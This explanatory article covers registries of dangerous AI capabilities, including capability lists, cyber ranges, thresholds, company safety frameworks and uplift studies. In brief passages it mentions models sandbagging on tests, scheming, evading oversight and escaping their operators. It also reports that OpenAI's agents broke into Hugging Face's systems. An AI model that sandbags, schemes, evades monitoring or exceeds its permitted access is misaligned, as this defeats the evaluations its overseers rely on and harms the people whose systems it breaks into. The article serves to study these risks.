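# Registries of known dangerous capabilities and their use in testing new AI models

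## What a registry of dangerous capabilities contains

A registry of dangerous capabilities is a maintained list of things that would make an AI model dangerous if it could do them, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, with tests to detect each one. Companies that build advanced AI models keep these registries, as do the government bodies and outside groups that test the models. They run new models through the tests, usually before release.

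Collections of known dangerous capabilities take four forms, though no known organisation runs one under the name "registry". The simplest is a written list, such as the nine capabilities that *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) sets out for developers and regulators. The second is a collection of tests. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has run one on frontier models (the most capable of their time) since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the first public analysis. The third is a public tracker that publishes scores for many models side by side, as the monitoring project behind *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* does. The fourth is a classified benchmark, which a US executive order in the Federal Register (2026) directs officials to develop for advanced cyber capabilities.

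All assessments of dangerous capabilities depend on someone deciding beforehand what to look for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that developers check whether a model has any of a set of prespecified capabilities and use the results to help decide what to do next.

### Basic terms

A *capability* is something a model can do when directed to, such as finding a flaw in software and writing code that exploits it. Capability differs from propensity, which is a model's tendency to use a skill harmfully. Shevlane and colleagues proposed separate tests for each, and a registry covers only capability. For example, a model that can construct a believable lie and keep track of what it must withhold to maintain it is capable of deception, even if it has never deceived a user.

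A *dangerous capability* is one that could contribute heavily to severe harm, either because a person misuses the model or because the model acts against its operators' intentions. Shevlane and colleagues meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe disruption of the social and political order. Their nine capabilities are cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested) and self-proliferation (escaping its operators, then earning money and buying computing power to run more AI systems). They left out skills that an attacker would want but that are too generally useful, such as browsing the internet. Deciding which capabilities belong on the list is therefore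 a matter of judgement, and so is calling many of the listed ones dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* notes that detecting software vulnerabilities is dual-use, because defenders need this skill as much as attackers do.

Because testers cannot let a model attack a real hospital to see whether it succeeds, they use a *proxy task*, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what developers test and includes a biology example, TroubleshootingBench, which draws on errors from real laboratory work. A model that can diagnose those errors has some of the knowledge needed to work on a pathogen. The test does not show whether a novice with the model's advice could carry out the work by hand.

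*Elicitation* is the use of prompting, tools or further training to bring out the best a model can do. Grading only a model's first written answer involves very little elicitation. Testers do more when they give the model a command line and let it continue after a failed attempt. The Frontier Model Forum allows testers to use every available method in what it calls maximal capability evaluations, which aim to find the upper limit of what a model can do. These are typically run on a model without its safety guardrails.

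A *threshold* is the result at which testers treat a model as having the capability, or as too close to it to rule out. Developers' safety policies contain more general thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, defines these as the levels at which a capability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. Because these thresholds describe real-world risk, someone has to convert them into test scores before testers can apply them, for example completion of a simulated network attack in half of all attempts. Some developers add a lower threshold as a warning. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, one developer tests its models for a defined level of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and also monitors an "alert threshold" for early signs that a model is approaching that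 level.

The *signature* of a capability is the pattern of test results that testers take as evidence for it. One test is often not enough. Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a string of text hidden on a vulnerable server. The AI Security Institute cautions in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that even the expert-level exercises test specific skills in isolation. A signature for network attack might therefore include both a high success rate on those exercises and completion of a longer attack that combines the skills.

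Testers can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a dangerous model that passes, such as one that could take over a company's network but ran out of its computing allowance during the test. A *false alarm* is a harmless model that testers flag. Mahmoud Ghanem, of the institute's cyber team, noted in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) that players post solutions to public capture-the-flag challenges online. A model may have seen those solutions in training, and could then score well on the challenge with little ability to attack an unfamiliar system.

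### Registries of capabilities and registries of models

The phrase "AI registry" more often refers to a database of models than to a list of dangerous capabilities. In *AI Model Registries* (2024), McKernon, Glasser and colleagues proposed that national governments keep central databases of frontier models. Developers would have to register a model before releasing it and confirm or update the record twice a year. The record would cover who built the model, its size, the computing power and data used to train it, its general architecture, the security around it and any evaluation results.

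Each record in a registry of capabilities describes something a model might be able to do, whereas a registry of models has a record for each model. The two kinds of registry are connected through the field for evaluation results, because a government that wants to compare those results across developers needs some agreement on which capabilities to test for and how.

The US Federal Select Agent Program, one of the precedents that McKernon and colleagues cite, has both a list of regulated substances and a database of the organisations that handle them. The list resembles a registry of capabilities, and the database resembles a registry of models. The comparison does not extend to enforcement, because inspectors can visit a laboratory and check what it holds, whereas a tester has to infer a model's capabilities from its behaviour under particular conditions.

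### The anatomy of an entry

A registry entry needs enough detail for a second tester to repeat the test and for a decision-maker to know what to do with the result. Eight fields cover this: the harm, the actor who would cause it, the capability that actor would need from the model, the test, the elicitation conditions, the threshold, the action that follows a match, and the version.

Harm and actor come first because they determine much of the rest. The Frontier Model Forum wants testers to start from a specific threat, such as someone who misuses a model through its public interface, or someone who has stolen the model but lacks the computing power to retrain it heavily. These two actors can get different things out of the same model, so testers should elicit its capabilities differently for each.

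The AI Security Institute's test "The Last Ones" shows how much of such a form a well-documented case can fill in. It is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks. The institute built it because real intrusions involve dozens of linked steps across several machines and network segments, which capture-the-flag exercises do not reproduce. According to Ghanem, those exercises typically run on a handful of Linux containers that can all reach one another, so a quick scan reveals the whole problem. The institute's ranges use virtual machines behind firewalls, with a mix of operating systems, so a model has to explore, backtrack and carry what it learns in one part of the network into another.

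The range has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover of a corporate network, and the AI Security Institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute's ranges represent small, undefended networks that the attacker has already gained access to. In the table, "not stated" means that neither of the institute's two posts gives the information for that field.

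| Field | "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|
| Harm | Full takeover of a corporate network |
| Actor | An attacker who already has access to the network and directs the model to proceed; skill and resources not stated |
| Capability | Carrying out a long chain of attack steps across a network without human help |
| Test | 32-step simulation; 20 hours of human work by the institute's estimate; no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts |
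| Elicitation conditions | Explicit instruction to attack, network access, and a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes); ten attempts at that budget for several models, five for others |
| Threshold | Not stated |
| Action on a match | Not stated |
| Version | No version number stated; the institute has since built harder ranges |

The two blank fields in the middle of the form matter most to anyone who wants to use it as a registry entry. The institute reports how far each model got and what it concludes from that. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the range, the institute concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended enterprise systems once someone had given it access. It did not name a score at which a developer should delay a release. This is probably because the institute tracks cyber progress to inform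 how governments prepare, while developers make the commitments that METR catalogues, such as conditions for halting a deployment.

The test field also has a gap in measuring whether a model can avoid detection by a monitoring system, which Ghanem said in early 2025 was probably the first thing to check when evaluating these risks. "The Last Ones" cannot measure this ability because it does not penalize a model for being noisy. Later ranges close only part of the gap. Zero Energy, the subject of the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. But Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the Zero Energy results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable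 security team.

### Why matching differs from malware scanning

The word "signature" is familiar from antivirus software. The simplest antivirus programs search each file for a list of byte sequences taken from known malicious programs. A file either contains one of these sequences or doesn't, so scanning it again with the same list gives the same result, and an operator can't find more by trying harder. Modern products also use other methods, but the analogy is only to exact matching.

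Some AI tests look much like this at the level of a single attempt. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the grading software checks only whether the model returned the hidden string. That result covers one attempt at one task, while the registry is meant to record whether the model can do this kind of task in general. Ghanem regarded the yes-or-no result as a weakness because it makes progress hard to measure: a model that failed at the last obstacle gets the same score as one that never got started. Testers can recover some of the lost information by dividing a task into checkpoints, as a 32-step range already does, or by reading the log of what the model tried.

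The score is also noisy. If a model completes a range on one attempt in ten, on average, and its attempts are independent, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With five attempts, the average number behind the institute's recent capture-the-flag results, the chance of no success rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. An attacker who makes fifty attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, so a tester and an attacker could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

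Results also depend on effort, meaning how many tokens a model can use. The institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its suite of shorter cyber tasks. This keeps results comparable over time but, according to the institute, understates what models can do. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When the institute removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too.

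A careful statement of a result includes its conditions. For example, the AI Security Institute estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, as long as the tasks resemble those in the institute's test suite. The 16-minute figure would change with a different token budget, success rate or set of tasks.

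A model can fail a capability test and still have the capability, whereas a clean antivirus scan at least establishes that the listed bytes are not in the file. Mythos Preview at first could not complete "Cooling Tower", a range the institute built around industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so the failure was poor evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. A newer version of the same model later completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. That version may simply have been more capable, but an entry that recorded only "Mythos Preview: no match" would still have misled readers.

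### Four views of what registries can do

People who build and study these tests disagree about how much a registry can achieve. Some favour a fixed list, with a test and a threshold for each capability, so that developers know in advance which results require them to act. Others want to measure how much a model helps someone cause a specific harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes this approach by examining how a model's performance changes a credible path to that harm. A third group would put more effort into searching without a list, because new models can have capabilities that nobody thought to include. The most sceptical argue that no test can show a capability to be absent, so passing one should carry little weight in a decision to release a model.

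## The case for a fixed list with a test for each capability

Supporters of a fixed list want developers to attach a public promise to each capability on it. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls these promises "if-then commitments". If a model has a certain capability, the developer must delay release or further development until certain protections are in place. Karnofsky calls the capability that triggers this obligation a tripwire.

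The main argument for this approach is that a company will find it harder to dismiss a bad test result if it published the test and its consequence a year earlier, when nobody knew which model the rule would delay. A finished model is worth a lot of money, and people who want to release it can usually find a reason to doubt an inconvenient result. They may decide that the test was unrealistic, or that the capability matters less than they used to think. Shevlane and colleagues anticipated the pressure to release in 2023, and advised developers not to promise customers or investors a release date, and to have other work ready for their computers in case a worrying result stopped a training run.

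An early list also gives developers time to prepare. Some protections need a lot of advance planning, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model). Karnofsky argues that if-then commitments let companies plan this work without slowing technology unnecessarily.

OpenAI's treatment of its model Astra is probably the best example of a list working as intended. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, dates from April 2025. It requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of a listed capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. More than sixteen months later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity. The company believed that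 the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model to receive this designation from OpenAI, and the company accepted that it therefore needed stronger safeguards.

The same case also shows a weakness of voluntary lists, which bind a developer only until the developer edits them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework when Astra was close to the Critical threshold. The company did have another reason to rewrite it, since its agents had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

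Written rules at least make it possible to check whether a company followed them. In a public log of changes to its own policy, Anthropic (2026) reviews its first year under the policy and admits that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as prompting the model to reason step by step before it answers. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It could identify the late tests as a lapse only because the policy set a specific deadline. The company then extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had pushed its teams to test often rather than well.

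A fixed list with a test for each capability could also help people compare models, though developers have so far made little such comparison possible. Two companies can list the same capability but measure it against different baselines. In the policies that METR collected in December 2025, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks how much expected harm a model adds, compared with a world without generative AI. Readers can't compare the two companies' results unless they know how much those baselines differ.

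### How a list is drawn up

Shevlane and colleagues named nine capabilities in 2023 and said the list was partial. Most are useful for gaining influence over people or threatening their security. Others, such as situational awareness, would mainly help a misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) avoid human oversight. Some of the descriptions already suggest a test. For example, the one for political strategy mentions a high score in forecasting competitions on world affairs.

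Shevlane and colleagues expected the most dangerous situations to involve several capabilities at once, so they did not think each capability could be judged alone. They also noted that a user could supply a missing capability or hire someone who had it. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its combined capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. This is a problem for a registry with a separate test for each entry, because a model could fall just short of every threshold and still have a dangerous combination of skills. They left it to later research to determine which combinations matter most.

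By the end of 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published relatively detailed frameworks of their own. Karnofsky's complaint was that they had given little explanation of how they chose what to include. He did not blame them for this, because a company that waited for thorough research might wait for years while its models improved. His sketch, published by the Carnegie Endowment, sets out five criteria that a capability should meet before it goes on a list:

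- It has a plausible threat model, meaning a route by which a widely available model with the capability would add to the risks society already faces.
- The protections against it are difficult. If a cheap fix exists, developers should apply it now and not wait for a test result.
- The potential damage is very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
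- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

Karnofsky's damage criterion counts only the harm that would remain after society had responded. AI that is good at fraud, for example, may not qualify, because early cases would lead banks to invest in detecting fraud, perhaps with the same AI, before the losses grew large enough to meet the criterion. The last criterion led him to concentrate on things that at least some human experts can already do and that a person could do remotely, which includes finding software flaws but not spying in person.

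This process produced six candidates. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: advising a non-expert on how to make and release one, and raising a moderately resourced state programme to the level of top experts. Two concern cyberattacks: bringing a middling state's operations up to the standard of the best intelligence services, and greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws. The other two are making mass persuasion much cheaper and automating AI research. Karnofsky thought the argument that a capability could cause very high damage was probably weaker for the cyber entries than for some of the others.

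He chose these candidates by talking with company staff, the US and UK government institutes and outside specialists, then making rough estimates of damage. None of the underlying threat models had an in-depth public report, so the dollar figures make the selection look more exact than it was. The figures are mainly useful because someone who disagrees with an entry can say which criterion it fails.

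With a list of severe capabilities, a developer may also get little warning before a model reaches one. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes listing the smaller skills that come earlier. Apollo, which studies whether AI models can deceive people and evade safety tests, defines these as skills a model needs to perform the dangerous action. It arranges them in zones from basic abilities to a "red line" of unacceptable risk. Its example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own.

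Under this proposal, a developer that found a precursor would report it to a government institute immediately, before releasing the model. The institute would protect the information more strictly the closer the precursor was to the red line, and would alert its counterparts in other countries. Apollo also wants companies to use precursors as triggers for their own safety commitments, partly because critics had found the existing triggers too vague and too hard for outsiders to verify.

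The zones depend on correctly identifying which skills are necessary. If a model can reach the same result in another way, it could cross the red line without passing through the earlier zones in order. For instance, a person planning a network intrusion may need to know a lot about each machine in advance, but a model that can try thousands of approaches might not. Precursors are therefore more useful as a reason to examine a model more closely than as evidence that a model without them is safe.

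### From an entry to a test

Karnofsky's entry on basic chemical and biological weapons shows the steps from a written capability to a usable test. It describes an AI that can match a human expert in advising someone who has a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no deep relevant expertise. The AI has the capability if its advice would give this person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

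The most direct test would be to recruit such people, give them basic equipment and the model, and tell them to make and release the weapon. A control group would attempt the same thing without the model. Nobody can run this experiment, but a practical test should approximate it.

Test designers can then divide the work of making a weapon into parts and find a proxy task for each, concentrating on the hardest parts. Participants might work in a laboratory with a pathogen that does not spread between humans but poses similar technical problems. The designers could also choose tasks that take less time than the real ones. In the most demanding version that testers could in principle run, which Karnofsky calls a "limit eval", the model would have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon.

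Limit evals are slow and expensive, so most testing has to use something cheaper. A cheaper test is informative if any model that fails it would also fail the limit eval. Suppose nobody could guide an amateur through the laboratory work without being able to answer certain written questions about it. If a model fails those questions, the tester can stop there. Passing them shows much less, since the model may still be unable to help a beginner whose experiment has gone wrong. Cheaper tests can therefore give reassurance about weak models, but not about models that have become good at the tests.

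According to Karnofsky, the tests in company frameworks in 2024 were mostly of this easier kind, which he thought was reasonable for the models of the time. If a model passed even the limit eval, he thought developers should assume a strong possibility that it had the dangerous capability and act accordingly, because they would have no practical way left to check.

Other entries need different tests. For the state weapons programme, Karnofsky points to the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information. A modern version would have people with some expertise use the model to attempt a task that normally takes top experts. For broad cyber operations, he suggests that professionals use the model to attack consenting organisations, without removing sensitive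 data, and then explain how they got in. For persuasion, specialists would try to use AI to change votes or opinions at a lower cost per person than television advertising or canvassing.

These are designs without results, and some would be hard to carry out. The persuasion test, for example, works only if the specialists try hard to find the best way to use the model. Still, outsiders can criticise a specific design more easily than a phrase such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which Karnofsky quotes from OpenAI's framework of the time.

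### What the current lists contain

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four entries. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has three "tracked categories", and Google DeepMind's version 3.0, as METR summarised it in December 2025, has five areas. The table compares them. A "no" means that the capability is not a main entry in that policy, though the company may still test for it.

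| Capability or risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes, in two entries | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No | No | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No | Yes |
| Misaligned models | Yes | No | Yes |

All three companies list chemical and biological weapons and the automation of AI research. The most surprising gap is that Anthropic does not list cyber capabilities, even though its Claude Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's simulated takeover of a corporate network. METR had counted cyber operations among the threats covered by an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic says that the policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and that it handles other concerns elsewhere. But a reader who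 used the list as a guide to what Anthropic's models can do would miss one of their best-documented dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic's entry on misaligned models also differs in kind from the others. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least moderate ability to act on their own and conceal what they are doing. The first two conditions depend on how an organisation uses the model, so a test of the model alone can't establish whether it meets the threshold.

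OpenAI's two frameworks cover different risks. In May 2026, the company published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not tracked categories in the older Preparedness Framework. The company still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

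The most common entries in the twelve company policies that METR compared were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Some companies also listed autonomous replication, large-scale persuasion or models that deceive their developers. Meta and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, listed only biological or chemical threats and cyberattacks. Cohere and Nvidia defined risk more broadly and included discrimination, which most of the others left out.

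The EU Code, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories must assess all four. They must also look for other systemic risks their model might pose, using what they know about the model, similar models and past incidents. The list is therefore a minimum, but much of the judgement about how far to look beyond it is left to the developer, which has an interest in not finding risks that would create more work.

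For each risk they identify, signatories to the Code have to define measurable levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. That unreached level, which METR quotes the Code as requiring, means there is always a higher level to test for. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, and Astra has reached Critical for cybersecurity. A later model could be far more capable than Astra and still get the same label.

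### How entries are added, changed and dropped

According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Capabilities that OpenAI understands less well or cannot yet test properly go into a separate group of research categories, which has included autonomous replication, bypassing safety mechanisms, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test).

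Requiring that a danger be measurable makes sense for a list that ties test results to actions, but a capability can then stay off the main list because nobody has a good test for it. Sandbagging is one example. A model that could sandbag well might undermine the tests for everything else on the list, and its skill would make the sandbagging hard to measure.

When OpenAI introduced this system in April 2025, it removed persuasion, a tracked category in its first framework. It also dropped an earlier rule against releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised the clearer categories and the greater attention to emerging threats, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that the company had downgraded or excluded key risk areas,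 and warned that OpenAI's own summary of the changes was incomplete. An incomplete summary is a problem for defenders of fixed lists because it makes changes harder for outsiders to notice.

According to Anthropic's changelog, in October 2024 the company stopped treating autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards and made it a checkpoint for further testing. It had chosen the threshold partly to have something in place while it learned more about the threats, and later concluded that the capability at the specified level did not justify the stronger safeguards. In the same revision, it also added automated AI research to the list, because rapid progress there could outpace its ability to evaluate new risks. In March 2025 it added an entry on help for state weapons programmes. The policy then covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, but the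 weapons entries in the July 2026 version list only chemical and biological ones.

The 2024 revision also dropped the requirement to specify tests in advance. Anthropic said predefined tests could miss emerging risks and could be too cautious compared with the threshold that mattered. Its best tests were also changing so often that board approval beforehand no longer seemed practical. The company committed instead to arguing, with evidence, that each model was far enough from the thresholds. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic says it still can't give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will be decisive.

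This is a serious challenge to the fixed-list view from one of the first companies to adopt it. Anthropic has kept a fixed list of capabilities but dropped the fixed test for each. Some of the advantages remain, since the company still has to explain publicly whether a model has crossed a published threshold. But a company that chooses its evidence after building the model has more room to reach the conclusion it wants. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem, noting that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment.

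Even writing the entry for a capability can be difficult, as automated AI research shows. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It revised the definition in April and again in July. In the July revision, it decided that a large speedup from AI tools would not count as crossing the threshold if other factors slowed research by as much, leaving overall progress steady. Anthropic said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

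The match came in November and was not based on a test of an existing model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a financial filing in which Anthropic says that it has met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The day before the filing, Anthropic published a document on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, saying that it does not think this model meets the threshold, though it is uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers expected as well as observed progress, so Anthropic can meet it before any of its models does. A registry that recorded only results for individual models could not include such a determination.

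The action attached to an entry can also change. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The current policy, rewritten in February 2026, commits it to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. Anthropic can still pause for other reasons, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that at the end of November 2026 it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. A company could make that decision without a list, so the pause is weak evidence that lists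 lead to action.

OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review at each stage from training to public release. The company has added safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Reviewers consider whether the protections as a whole are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to. Capability tests still matter, but a test result decides less on its own than it used to.

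### Whether similar lists share the same gaps

One objection to a fixed list is that everyone who copies it will overlook the same dangers, and there is good evidence for this. Karnofsky knew of no major effort to define thresholds or build dangerous capability tests outside four broad domains: chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion, and autonomy. He had consulted the company teams and government institutes already working in those domains, so his own list was likely to be similar to theirs. The 2023 paper also had authors at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three companies whose lists the table compares.

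Regulation does not necessarily add an independent check on whether the list is complete, because lawmakers can borrow ideas from company frameworks and companies can then base new frameworks on the law. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's and New York's laws on frontier AI and for the EU's AI Act. OpenAI then wrote its second framework to show how it meets the Californian and European rules.

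Several groups could list the same capabilities because those are the most serious dangers, so similar lists do not prove that people copied without thinking. There has also been some selection since 2023. Political strategy was one of the original nine capabilities, but it does not appear by name among the threats that METR found in any of the twelve company policies. The similarity of the policies does not show whether this is a sensible omission or a gap that all twelve share.

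The best reply to the objection is that overlap lets testers check one another's work. METR did this in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it received a private version of Anthropic's report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Because the threshold was published, METR could identify the judgement on which they might differ, rather than say only that it was more worried than Anthropic.

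That review was not fully independent, since Anthropic could redact non-public information from it. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the review's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. This gives readers some protection, but they still rely on a reviewer whose access the company controls.

How much a second check adds depends on how different it is from the first. Suppose two testers each miss a dangerous model one time in five. If their errors are independent, both will miss it only one time in twenty-five. If they use the same questions and elicit the model's capabilities in the same way, they may miss the same models, and the second test will add almost nothing. This is a reason for testers to share a list of capabilities but design their tests separately. Apollo suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could help developers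 reach a preliminary agreement on precursors, which standards bodies could then formalise. Such an agreement would make warnings easier to compare, but extending it to the test materials would weaken the cross-check.

Even well-designed cross-checks apply only to capabilities that someone has listed. To find new entries without relying on other people's lists, Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers monitor how a model behaves after release, including uses they had not foreseen, and design new tests in response.

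## The case for measuring help towards a specific harm

Karnofsky's entry on chemical and biological weapons specifies the kind of person the model would be helping. Supporters of measuring help towards a specific harm would require this of every entry. They argue that a skill is dangerous only if it lets a particular actor overcome something that currently stops them from causing a particular harm, so a high score on an isolated test may be weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

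Carter Musheno made this argument for CSIS in August 2026, using the image of a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor. Its height represents how hard that point is to reach, not how bad the harm would be. The ladder is what the actor can use to get there, such as money, expertise, equipment and access. A state weapons programme already has much of its ladder, while a novice has very little. An AI model can add some missing rungs, for example by writing code or working out why an experiment failed. But someone who learns from a model how to enrich uranium still needs centrifuges, and someone who uses one to write propaganda still needs an audience.

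On this account, a model's skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Musheno thinks an evaluation should measure six things:

- the harmful outcome, and the point at which it becomes feasible
- the actor, and what that actor already has
- the obstacle that the model removes or weakens
- the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise
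- the human help and physical constraints that remain
- whether the same capability also helps defenders

The AI Security Institute's simulated takeover of a corporate network covers the first item fairly well but can't cover the fourth, because nobody measured how far the same attacker would have got without the model.

Musheno's example from the life sciences shows why it matters who uses a capability. In 2026, researchers used AI models trained on genetic data to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. A list of skills might record this simply as "designs working viruses". But the work required expert researchers, specially trained models and a lot of laboratory screening, so the capability would be of little help to a novice. It could be more help to a well-equipped laboratory or a skilled insider.

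The usual measure of what a model adds is *uplift*, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they already had. The Frontier Model Forum describes the standard way to measure it, a controlled trial in which two groups attempt the same task, one that can use the model and one that can only search the web. The difference between their results indicates the extra risk from the model.

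### Three kinds of assessment

Few developers could run such a trial for every model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three kinds of assessment that developers use, from the cheapest to the most realistic.

In a *relative capability assessment*, a developer compares a new model's scores with those of an earlier model that it judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, it probably adds no more biological risk than the old one. The comparison takes only days because software runs most of the tests. It is much less informative when the new model scores higher, especially near a threshold, where a few extra points could reflect progress towards a dangerous capability. Even a lower score can mislead if the model has gained a new kind of ability that would be useful in a laboratory.

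In a *bottleneck assessment*, experts first identify what currently prevents the harm. If they think novices fail for lack of laboratory skill, the developer tests whether the model can get a novice through laboratory procedures. This can take a few days to a couple of weeks. Developers often use expert performance as the cut-off. If novices with the model do much worse than a specialist, the obstacle is probably still there. The main weakness is that experts may choose the wrong obstacle. Someone could also overcome the obstacle by combining two models with different strengths, neither of which would be enough alone.

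In a *threat simulation assessment*, participants attempt a large part of the scenario, with proxy tasks in place of the dangerous parts. This gives the most direct evidence of the three because nobody has to guess which step is the obstacle. But the organisers have to provide a clear goal and often a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. A simulation may also show no uplift because it had too few participants to detect it. The Frontier Model Forum considers these studies too demanding to run on every model, and suggests using them periodically to measure the risk from a whole generation of models.

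### Written work and laboratory work

Uplift trials have found large effects on tasks done at a desk, but much smaller and less certain effects in the laboratory. In a study by the AI Security Institute, non-experts tried to write feasible step-by-step laboratory instructions for a virology procedure. The odds of success were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

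This means their chance of success was less than 4.7 times as high, because odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.25. Multiplying that by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, or a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times the original rate. If half of the internet group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would imply a rate of 82% with the model. The effect is large in either case, but it applies only to writing instructions. The institute's laboratory tests of some AI-written protocols show that the instructions can work, but not that a novice could carry them out.

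Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also found a large effect. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with access to AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The participants with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets that allowed the comparison. The sample was small and participants knew which group they were in, but these limitations seem unlikely to account for an effect this large.

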